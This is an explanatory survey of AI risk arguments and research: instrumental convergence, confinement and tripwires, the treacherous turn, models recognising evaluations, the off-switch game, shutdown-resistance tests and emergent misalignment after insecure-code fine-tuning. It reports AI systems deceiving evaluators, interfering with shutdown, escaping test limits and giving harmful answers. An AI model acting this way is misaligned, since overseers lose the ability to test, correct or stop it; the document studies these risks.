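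The weakness of this test is that random desires hardly resemble goals. If every possible world gets an independent value, you can't infer the value of a world with a million and one paperclips from the value of a world with a million. Goals such as making paperclips, curing diseases or earning money have far more structure. Similar outcomes have similar values, and more of something is usually better, so extra resources usually help. Convergence may therefore be stronger among recognisable goals than Gallow's results suggest. But limited tasks are recognisable goals too. In his own example, an agent wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to improve its mind or collect resources would only delay the delivery.

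Gallow sets aside the objection that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, though he calls the concern fair. He ends by calling for careful empirical work on whether AI systems will have desires and what they are likely to want.

### The timing problem

Goal preservation survives Gallow's test best, but it faces another objection. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument for goal preservation, which is that a system that cares only about maximising some quantity will never take an action that it expects to make it stop caring about that.

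In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, having good reasons for those ends. Bostrom's thesis relies only on means-rationality. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. They argue that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

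In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied with a simplified version of another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. The critic argued that she is already being irrational at that moment, because keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it. Southan and his co-authors anticipated this kind of objection and reply that Marian will never fail at a goal she still has when she fails. This seems a weak answer, because someone can neglect a necessary means today even if the consequences come later.

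The exchange does identify an assumption in the usual argument. An agent might judge the whole future by its present goal, or judge each moment by the goal it will have then. Another participant in the discussion expressed the difference with two quantities that an agent might maximise:

- **Present goal throughout:** E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]
- **Goal at each moment:** E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the value that the agent's present goal gives to a state, Vₜ is the value given by whatever goal it has at time t, and E is the expected total. Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips a day for two days, or make ten today and then switch to wanting cakes. Under its present goal, keeping that goal is worth 20 in total and switching is worth only 10, so a machine of the first kind will keep it. A machine of the second kind also counts tomorrow's cakes, so it may well prefer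 to switch. If it could choose any new goal, it would choose one that was extremely easy to satisfy.

Neither rule follows from intelligence alone, and training may not produce either in a pure form. In the same discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons. The timing problem is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals than to the claim that many capable agents would.

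### What the theses predict about a particular system

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion between Bostrom's and Gallow's. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks the claim may not help much in predicting what an agent will do. Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a large sum of money gives a system more power than a good reputation does if the system needs to buy chips, but not if it needs people's trust.

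Tarsney argues that the thesis becomes more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled almost everything would have most of the options it might want, whatever its goals were. This fits Bostrom's remarks about superintelligences without rivals. It also means that the thesis is least informative about the weak systems people can study and most informative about systems too powerful to test safely.

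Even a desire for power may not be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which may seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defences, including the power-seeking theorems, establishes that version.

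The orthogonality thesis makes it credible that a superintelligence could have no concern for people. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect many such systems to favour keeping their options and goals, and acquiring resources when these are easy enough to get. Forecasting what a particular system will do also requires knowing what its training has led it to pursue, how heavily it weighs that against everything else, and which actions are open to it. Tests of how models respond to shutdown can supply some of this information for the models tested.

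## Why confinement, testing and shutdown might fail

The makers of a superintelligence might not know what goals its training had produced. They could still restrict what it can do, test it before relying on it, and keep a way to switch it off. But these measures would have to work against a system better than its makers at planning, persuasion and computer security.

### Four kinds of capability control

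Bostrom's 2014 book describes four ways to limit what a system can do:

- **Boxing** restricts its contact with the outside world, either physically or by limiting the information that goes in and out.
- **Incentives** make cooperation the system's best option, for example through rewards that only people can give.
- **Stunting** limits its abilities by giving it slow hardware or little information.
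- **Tripwires** are automatic checks that shut the system down if it shows signs of danger.

In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains that Bostrom wants such measures in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over people, who might no longer be able to restrict it.

Boxing trades usefulness for safety. A computer in a sealed metal room with no network, screen or operator could probably do no harm, but it could not help anyone cure a disease. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a compromise proposed by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which the system may answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million messages, which leaves far less room for manipulation than an hour of conversation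 but is also far too little to describe a new vaccine. Even one false answer could do great harm if the question was whether a drug is safe.

A confined system might also persuade someone to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations and talked some volunteers into letting him out. He has never published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether the same approach would work on trained staff with strict procedures. Confinement has already failed with systems well short of superintelligence. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had gone beyond the intended limits of tests and entered other organisations' computer systems.

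Incentives that make a system safer can also make it less useful. *Superintelligence 13*, the reading-group notes on this part of Bostrom's book, mentions a system that cares very little about distant rewards. If a reward lost half its value with each day of delay, one due in thirty days would be worth less than a billionth of the same reward today. The system would then hardly ever find a slow plan to take power worth the immediate risk of discovery, but it would also have little reason to work on a drug that was slow to develop. Alfonseca and colleagues add that the system might not trust people to notice that it had earned the reward, or to deliver it.

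It is hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful, since a strong system may infer a lot from very little information. One commenter on *Superintelligence 13* suggested keeping a system ignorant of certain subjects, such as programming, chip design and genetics. The commenter accepted that this would limit the system's uses, but thought it would still make an excellent service robot. Another doubted that the ban on programming could work, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence. This doubt is more plausible if a single underlying ability explains the common factor in benchmark scores.

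According to the notes, boxing, stunting and tripwires mostly gain time, because another developer may build a system without them. This may be too pessimistic, according to the same notes, since a restricted system might be nearly as useful as an unrestricted one, or might help people reach a safer situation. The notes also cite the economist Robin Hanson, who puts more weight on institutions. He thinks people trust their neighbours mainly because laws and customs keep the peace, and that AI systems could operate under the same arrangements. This seems plausible for many systems of similar strength, but institutions offer much less protection against a single system that could overpower them.

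### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that perfect containment is mathematically impossible. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose someone had written a checker that always worked out, in a finite time, whether a program would harm people. The proof shows that this checker could also solve the halting problem:

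1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world, and then carries out some harmful action.
3. The new program reaches the harmful action only if T halts. It therefore causes harm if T halts, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T halts.

Since no procedure can do this for every T and I, the checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as input. Perfect containment would require a procedure that can always determine whether the system is about to cause harm, and no such procedure exists.

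The proof is valid, but it shows much less than the Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, suggests. None of the four steps depends on intelligence. T can be a few lines of code, so the same proof rules out a perfect checker for phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people use their phones every day without any formal guarantee that an app won't set off a catastrophe, though they doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

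The proof also concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program, whereas a developer needs to know about only one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, makes this point. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Researchers have also proved mathematically that an operating system meets its specification, using a method called formal verification.

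Alfonseca and colleagues use another example to show how hard particular cases can be. A "busy beaver" is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols possible for its size before halting. They noted that nobody knew whether about 40 of the machines with five internal states ever halt. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, but larger sizes remain unsolved. The example supports both sides, because people can solve some cases that no general method covers, but the difficulty rises very quickly with size.

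A checker could avoid having to judge every program by approving only those it had proved safe and refusing the rest. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the impossibility proof, objected in the institute's announcement that nobody could tell whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had already stopped it. A deadline would solve this problem, since the checker could refuse any program it had not cleared in time. Such a checker is therefore possible, but it would trade usefulness for safety, because it would also reject many harmless programs.

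Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that developers should build systems from parts already proved safe, instead of checking an arbitrary system afterwards. A standard neural network always finishes its calculation, so in principle someone could test it on every possible input, but an input of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It takes less computation to have a second program check each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The guarantee then depends on how reliably the second program identifies unacceptable outputs, and Melo and colleagues say that defining this program is the main difficulty.

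They add that the guarantee can disappear when a network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the loop may never end. They propose forcing the agent to reach a final state after a fixed number of steps. This makes it possible in theory to determine whether the agent is safe, though the calculation could still take far too long.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate such proposals. They say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people will want a superintelligence to work on epidemics and poverty, where the inputs can't be restricted in this way. CSER answers that a system doesn't need to run arbitrary programs to solve hard problems, and that engineers could design it not to.

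Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which is roughly that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property. They conclude that nobody may be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this, finding that the theorem doesn't apply in general to traits of machines, such as being contained or moral. Deciding whether a machine has such a trait is therefore not necessarily impossible. Fox's finding doesn't refute the proof from the halting problem or show how anyone would decide whether a machine has such a trait.

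Yampolskiy reaches the same pessimistic conclusion by a more practical argument. According to Koçak and colleagues, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more while the system kept changing itself. This claim does not follow from the halting problem, and it sets a very high standard, since people accept small risks from aircraft and power stations. But it does point to the harder problem, which is that a proof of safety covers only what people thought to specify, and nobody knows how to specify "harm to humans" completely.

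### The treacherous turn

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can watch how it behaves instead. Bostrom's argument about the treacherous turn is meant to show that this could fail even if they are careful and every test goes well.

Suppose a company trains a system that ends up with a goal its developers did not intend. If the system pursued that goal openly while it was weak, they would retrain it or switch it off. A system capable enough to understand this has a reason to behave well, and as it becomes more capable, it gets better at working out what its developers want to see. Each more intelligent version therefore causes fewer accidents than the last, and the developers respond by giving it more freedom and more important work. Once it is strong enough to succeed without their approval, it no longer has that reason to behave well and acts on the unintended goal.

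The developers' reasoning would have been sensible for almost any other technology. For a weak system, more intelligence means fewer accidents, because a car that recognises pedestrians better hits fewer of them. Bostrom claims that this relationship can reverse at a level of intelligence the developers have not yet observed.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model could recognise the test. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 99 per cent of the time, and a dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test passes 20 per cent of the time. One pass then lowers the probability of danger from 10 to about 2 per cent. But if a dangerous model always recognises the test and passes as often as a safe one, the probability stays at 10 per cent however many times the model passes.

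Repeated testing can still provide strong evidence if a dangerous model recognises only some of the tests. A model that recognises a random half of them, and misbehaves in the rest, has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten in a row. This assumes that the tests it fails to recognise are spread across all kinds of test. Repeated testing would help much less if the model missed routine tests but reliably noticed those that offered it a chance to do something drastic.

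A treacherous turn can happen without concealment. Bostrom imagines a system whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the system is weak, it does this best by being helpful and pleasant. Once it is capable enough, it finds that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. It had no secret plan, so even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong before the change.

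For the strategic version to occur, a system needs a goal that extends beyond its present task, an understanding of its situation, and the ability to judge when it is strong enough. Its goal also has to survive further training. A system would probably not acquire all of these at once, so developers might see clumsy attempts at deception before any successful one, which is a good reason to study weaker systems closely. But if developers simply trained away every deception they noticed, they might be left with a system that deceives them in ways they can't detect.

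Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares the treacherous turn argument with a position in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists say that suffering which looks pointless is not evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people can't understand. In an article for IEET, Danaher points out that this relies on a great difference in knowledge and power to block an ordinary inference from experience, and he finds the same pattern in the treacherous turn. Critics reply that sceptical theism severely limits what people can claim to know, and Danaher thinks this objection applies to the AI argument too.

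The comparison most weakens the view that no behaviour could ever count as evidence of safety. If that view were right, good behaviour would also prove nothing about the programs people already trust. The weaker claim, that good behaviour proves little when a system can tell it is being observed, doesn't have this consequence, and researchers can measure whether a system can tell.

### Whether models recognise tests

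In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can tell when they are being tested. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate the probability that each came from a test. A model's score was the chance that it gave a randomly chosen test example a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

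These models were answering a direct question, so their answers do not show that they would suspect a test unprompted, but models sometimes do. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company's published account of its tests, reported that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found no flagrant misconduct in preliminary testing. However, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

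Recognising a test also appears to change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information from a user or secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 model. But models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning mentioned a test, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from better recognition of tests. When Anthropic suppressed patterns inside Sonnet 4.5's network that it associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

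None of this shows that the models were hiding long-term goals. Many tests are so contrived, with implausible companies and conveniently placed secrets, that a person would also find them suspicious. A model trained on articles about AI safety may comment that a scenario looks artificial simply because people often do. A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is if it treats the scenario as fiction and plays the villain.

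Even if the most harmless explanation is right, tests become less reliable evidence of how a model will behave in real situations. Counting how often a model mentions a test does not solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real conversations, but a more capable model may notice smaller differences from real use.

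### Corrigibility

Some critics think all this is beside the point because people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. *Superintelligence 13* quotes a review by the science writer Brian Clegg, who suggested that people could, if necessary, shut down the power station that supplies the system. Kelly thought engineers would reprogram any system that made decisions people disliked, as they do now, and found it very hard to imagine how a system would end up locking them out.

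Both are right about current systems in ordinary circumstances. Cutting the power is much less useful against a system that has copies in several countries or runs services people depend on. People also have to know that something is wrong before they can act. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13* thought people could stop a runaway AI by switching off the world's computers and networks for days, but that this would kill millions of people and cause a long global depression.

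In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to design an agent that lacks the usual instrumental reason to resist being switched off. A corrigible agent cooperates when its makers try to correct it, modify it or shut it down. They wanted an agent that would shut down when someone pressed a button, would neither prevent people from pressing it nor trick them into pressing it, and would make sure any systems it built also obeyed the button. Until the button was pressed, the agent should do its normal work.

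One approach is to compensate the agent for being shut down. Suppose it expects a value of 10 from finishing its work and nothing if someone presses the shutdown button. Without compensation, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed. With a compensation of 8, it still loses by shutting down, so it still has a reason to resist. With 12, it will try to get someone to press the button. Only a compensation of exactly 10 leaves it indifferent, and that amount has to change whenever the agent's prospects change.

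Even then, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) summarises the result as an agent that is, at best, indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. Melo and colleagues suggest a penalty for running past a deadline, larger than any reward the system could earn. This would give the system a reason to stop on time, but not to let anyone stop it earlier.

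### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give a machine an incentive not to disable its off switch. In their model, a robot's goal is to satisfy a particular human's preferences, but it has incomplete information about what they are. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, could be positive or negative. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

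Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2. A faultless human would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so deferring is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6. The robot therefore does better by its own standards if it leaves the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

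The result changes if people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 30 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9. Deferring is worth (0.95 × 0.7 × 10) − (0.05 × 0.3 × 10) = 6.5, so the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Value of deferring to a human who errs 30% of the time |
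|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 6.9 |

In this example, the robot prefers to defer to the human only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's probability of being wrong about the action. If the human errs 30 per cent of the time, the robot no longer defers once it is more than 70 per cent sure that the action is right.

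People would sometimes want a machine to stop its user from switching it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might consider all people similarly unfit to decide when to shut it down.

They also analyse a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve, its incentive to defer is

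Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

- **Δ** is the value of deferring minus the value of the robot's best alternative.
- **μ** and **σ²** are the mean and variance of the robot's beliefs about U.
- **E[π′]** measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises.
- **Pr(C)** is the probability that the human overrules what the robot thinks is best.

The main criticism of the approach is that the robot loses its incentive to defer as it learns what the human wants. As it learns, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term of the formula, which is the only positive one. The incentive therefore falls to zero if the human is faultless and becomes negative if the human is fallible. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, meaning that once a system has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has no further reason to listen to them.

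A robot can be certain about what people want and still be wrong, for instance because its designers gave it a mistaken model of human behaviour. People would then most need to switch it off when it had least reason to allow it. This weakens the defence that a robot that really knew what people wanted would not need correcting. The model also makes the convenient assumption that people err far less when more is at stake. If someone errs 30 per cent of the time when 10 units are at stake, the model implies an error rate of only about 0.02 per cent when 100 are. With a superintelligence, people might understand the highest-stakes decisions least.

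Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot permanently unsure about what people want. A robot that is too uncertain does less good for people, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their game is limited because the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about people's preferences in other ways might disable the switch first and learn what they want afterwards.

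Later work has kept the basic result but added conditions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasises that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate how much the human values each outcome. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may disable it. The analysis assumes that both sides know the robot's starting beliefs, which the paper calls unlikely in practice.

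All these models also assume that the robot aims to do what the human wants. A system whose only goal was to calculate pi could be very unsure about human preferences and still have no reason to defer to them. In the off-switch game, shutdown therefore depends on some success at value loading.

### Shutdown tests on current models

Language models don't explicitly calculate expected values like the robot in the game, so researchers have tested how they respond to shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference was 97 per cent of trials.

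Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models were told both to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which mattered more. When the researchers repeated an early version of the experiment and stated that the shutdown took priority, the interference stopped in the models they tested. If a strong drive for self-preservation had caused the interference, a clearer instruction should not have made so much difference.

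Palisade's results are harder to explain by ambiguity alone, because some models interfered with shutdown despite being explicitly told not to. But they were also less likely to obey that instruction when it came from the developer rather than the user, even though companies usually train models to prioritize the developer. This looks more like inconsistent training than a stable desire to survive. Another possible cause is that developers reward models for finishing tasks, so the models learn to work around obstacles. They would then resist shutdown only because it stops them from finishing.

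If the problem is ambiguous instructions, developers can write clearer ones and train models to follow them. If the problem comes from rewarding models for finishing tasks, developers also have to reward them for stopping when told to. Either cause could make a shutdown switch fail even if the model doesn't value its own existence. The tests are also simple and artificial, so a model that shuts down when told to in one may have recognised it as a test.

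## Why giving a system human values might be hard

Value loading means choosing the values, expressing them in a form a machine can use, and getting the machine to hold them, so that it acts on them even in situations its developers never tested. A developer might choose excellent values but describe them badly, or describe them well to a system that understands the description but does not act on it. Early writers worried most about expressing the values, but since language models arrived, the debate has mainly been about getting machines to hold them.

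### Wishes taken literally

Bostrom uses "perverse instantiation" for cases where a system does what its makers asked, but in a way they did not foresee and would have rejected. In Danaher's retelling of one example for IEET, a system with the goal of making people smile could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a grin, which is much more efficient than telling jokes. If the programmers forbid direct interference with those muscles, the system could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on.

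*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes on Bostrom's chapter about such failures, calls a failure "malignant" if it involves human extinction, leaving no second try. It adds that a malignant failure requires a good deal of success first, because only a very competent system could cause one. The flaw in the goal could stay hidden while the system was weak, as with the system that wanted to make its sponsor happy.

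In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) illustrates why it might be hard to describe a human goal properly to a machine. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness needs a utility function that captures it. A dictionary is little help, because it defines happiness with words such as "pleasure" and "contentment", which also need definitions, and the definitions must end in something a computer can calculate. Bostrom expects similar trouble with justice, freedom or human rights.

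Yudkowsky attributes the difficulty to the complexity of human value. In an essay quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he imagines someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie could grant this by throwing her out. The person would also need to specify that she be alive, and then that she be healthy, since she could survive with terrible burns. Each correction reveals another value that nobody had thought to mention. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description would cover all the judgements a person would make, but he thinks it would be long and would not reduce to happiness or any other single quantity.

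He also argues that value is fragile, so leaving out one part could ruin the rest. For a system without a dislike of boredom, for example, the best possible future might be one excellent experience repeated forever. But this example removes a whole value, and a system that had every value slightly wrong might produce a future only slightly worse.

### Selecting on an imperfect measure

How much damage a small error does depends on how hard the system searches for high scores. Suppose a system rates each option with a score that is the sum of the option's true value and an error. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the usual bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 4 owes as much of its score to error as to value, on average, so its expected true value is 2. In general:

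Expected true value = score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the error's standard deviation were three times that of the true value, its variance would be nine times as large, and an option scoring 4 would have an expected true value of only 0.4. But options with higher scores would still be better on average, so more searching would still help.

This changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The table compares the normal case with a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of heavy tails. Half of all Cauchy errors lie between −1 and 1, so most look unremarkable.

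| How rare a score this high is | Score, normal error | Expected true value | Score, heavy-tailed error | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 option in 100 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 32 | 0.06 |
| 1 option in 430 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 137 | 0.015 |
| 1 option in a million | 6.7 | 3.4 | 318,000 | 0.000006 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, the top scores come almost entirely from error. An option with a one-in-a-million score is then no better, on average, than one picked at random.

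This partly supports the argument about superintelligence, because a more capable system can consider more options, including some that affect the measurement itself. A camera that counts smiles makes an ordinary error when it mistakes a grimace for a smile, but a system that could feed the camera false images could record any number of smiles, far more than people could really produce.

An expected true value of zero is only that of an average option, so to predict a terrible outcome, the argument must also show that high-scoring options tend to be harmful, for instance because they use up things people need. If true value has heavier tails than the error, a very high score mostly reflects true value. Designers can also limit the search. With the Cauchy errors above, an option picked at random from the top tenth has an expected true value of about 0.3, far better than the top scorer among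 a million. But limiting the search this way means giving up the best options in cases where the measure was accurate.

### Choosing the values

Even with a perfect method for giving a system values, designers would still have to choose the values. If designers in the seventeenth century had fixed a machine's values permanently, they might well have included approval of slavery. Bostrom's answer is indirect normativity, in which designers specify a method for working out what to value and leave the system to apply it, since the system would be better at this than they are.

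In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition. The system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. The main objection is that they might not agree, since two people could learn all the same facts, reason without mistakes and still differ about how much animals matter or whether tradition deserves respect. The result could also depend on whose wishes count and on the order in which the imagined people learn things. If the answer was surprising, nobody could easily tell whether it was right.

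Bostrom also considers telling the system to do whatever is morally right. This avoids deciding whose wishes count, but if there are no moral truths, the instruction has no content. If there are, they could require a great sacrifice, such as replacing humanity with beings that feel more pleasure. He therefore suggests a weaker rule, under which the system does what people's extrapolated wishes favour as long as it is morally permissible. This would rule out the sacrifice only if it is morally permissible to refuse it.

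These may be problems for later. Barnett reads coherent extrapolated volition as an ideal for a world that has solved the rest of alignment, and quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the difficulty he has in mind is getting a powerful system to refrain from killing everyone, which developers can't reliably do with present techniques, rather than giving it exact human values. People who disagree about almost everything else could agree that a system shouldn't kill everyone.

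### Russell's uncertain machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that giving a machine any fixed objective is a mistake. He proposes a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would treat a request for coffee as evidence that someone wants coffee at roughly the usual cost, not as an order to get it by any means. It would also have a reason to ask before doing anything drastic, because it could be wrong about what the person wants. In the off-switch game, a formal model of this idea, the machine's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain. That problem applies to the whole proposal.

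People's behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what they value, because they make mistakes. Suppose a machine gives equal odds to a driver preferring a fast route or a scenic one, and the driver takes the scenic one. If the machine assumes that drivers choose the route they prefer 90 per cent of the time, it should put the probability that this driver prefers the scenic route at 90 per cent. If it assumes 60 per cent, the probability should be only 60 per cent. The driver's choice alone can't show which assumption is right, so the designers have to supply an account of human error, and any mistake in that account carries over into what the machine learns about people's preferences.

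People's preferences also conflict with one another and change over time. A machine that serves millions of people has to weigh their preferences against one another, which brings back the problem of choosing values. It might also change people's preferences if that is easier than satisfying their current ones, unless its aim rules this out.

Russell's proposal still has an advantage over a fixed goal, since it doesn't require anyone to list human values in advance. Frontier models share this advantage to some extent, because developers train them on human writing and judgements. But that training does not give a model an explicit aim of satisfying preferences it is uncertain about.

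### The dispute over language models

Most stories about literal-minded machines date from when people expected programmers to write a machine's goal by hand. A language model asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building doesn't recommend throwing her out. Barnett argued in 2023 that this ability to interpret requests as intended should lead MIRI's researchers to think alignment is easier than they had believed.

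Barnett's argument concerns what MIRI called value identification, the problem of finding a function that separates valuable outcomes from others. According to Barnett, GPT-4 was on the way to solving it about as well as an average person would. He distinguishes this from merely understanding what people value, since a system could understand that and still lie about it or refuse to answer. Anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible reply. In principle, developers could use such replies as a measure of value for another machine.

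According to Barnett, MIRI replies that the hard part was always getting a system to care about human values. The institute's technical agenda uses contraception as an analogy. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, a superintelligence could understand its makers' intentions without being motivated to follow them.

Barnett accepts that this is a separate problem and that GPT-4 did not solve it. But he thinks MIRI used to regard both problems as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The first fault he identified was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that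 he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early.

Barnett has the better case on the history, but his restatement a year later matters more for safety. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, which requires more than knowing what the user meant. A model that did this reliably would be acting on human intentions.

Two gaps remain. GPT-4's judgements are an imperfect measure, and a much stronger system searching for outcomes that GPT-4 would rate highly could find ones that GPT-4 is wrong about. The evidence also comes mostly from ordinary requests, which resemble the ones developers train models on, so it is less informative about what a model would do under strong pressure, with far more power, or after further training. Researchers have tested the effects of further training in detail.

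### Broad misconduct from narrow training

In an experiment published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80 per cent of the time. It also began to say that AI should enslave people, to praise Nazi ideology and to suggest that someone who was tired of her husband hire a killer.

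The researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming and had another model score the answers for harm. The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, up from 0 per cent before the training. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

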